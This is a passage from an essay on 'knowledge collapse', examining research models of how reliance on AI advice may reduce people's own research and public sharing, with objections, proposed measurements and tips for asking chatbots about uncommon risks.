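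More accurate AI therefore improves people's lives up to a point and then makes them worse. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately limit how precise personal advice is, though this would be hard to defend to someone who needs good advice now. In their model, by contrast, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data improved learning in every setting the paper considered, while replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect.

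### Objections and missing measurements

The main result about personal advice depends on strong assumptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is unlikely where professional standards, curiosity or institutional duties keep people researching. Doctors, for example, have to complete years of training however good the software is. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical people in separate generations, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the results about stability.

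The basic version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although the paper mentions AI's role in designing proteins. In an extension where AI produces some new knowledge, general knowledge can still fall sharply but never reaches zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite two observed changes that fit their mechanism. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and people read and write less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These changes are evidence that people contribute less in public, which is one step in the argument, but they don't show that programmers know less. Users may already have answered some of the missing Stack Overflow questions many times.

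A similar decline in advice forums could make survivorship bias worse. When someone asks a forum whether to leave a job, people who regret leaving theirs can reply, even if they would never have written an article about it. If the person asks a chatbot instead, those people can't reply, and later readers find no discussion. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by counting first-hand accounts of failure on such forums before and after chatbots became common.

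Applying either model to startup advice would require more measurements. Researchers could randomly give some would-be founders free access to a chatbot and record how many other sources each founder consulted, whether they learned of uncommon risks such as personal loan guarantees, and whether they later shared their experience publicly. This would show how much people cut back on research, and the prediction of collapse depends mostly on that amount.

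Simulations suggest that moderate use of language models need not do much harm. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models an archive to which both people and language models contribute. The archive's quality kept improving with a moderate amount of AI text, as long as people combined their own study with AI answers. It declined when AI text dominated or people relied too heavily on AI answers, but stricter checks on new material prevented most of these declines.

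### Asking for uncommon knowledge

A chatbot can also give people knowledge they would not have found otherwise. Someone with no friends in business may not know that a bank can ask a founder to guarantee a company's loan personally. That person can ask, "What uncommon problems have ruined people in my position?" without already knowing the answers. They would need better keywords to find those answers with a search engine, and a friend might not know the answers either.

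Asking for several answers brings out options that a single answer usually omits, and the research and commercial staff who used AI went beyond their own specialities. But the benefit depends on people asking for more than one answer.

The review by Sourati and colleagues cites evidence that asking a language model for a particular group's view often produces only the group's average opinion, and sometimes stereotypes about it. A founder who asks a chatbot to answer as someone whose company failed may therefore get a believable but invented story. Asking it to find first-hand accounts and link to them is safer, because the founder can open the links and read what went wrong.
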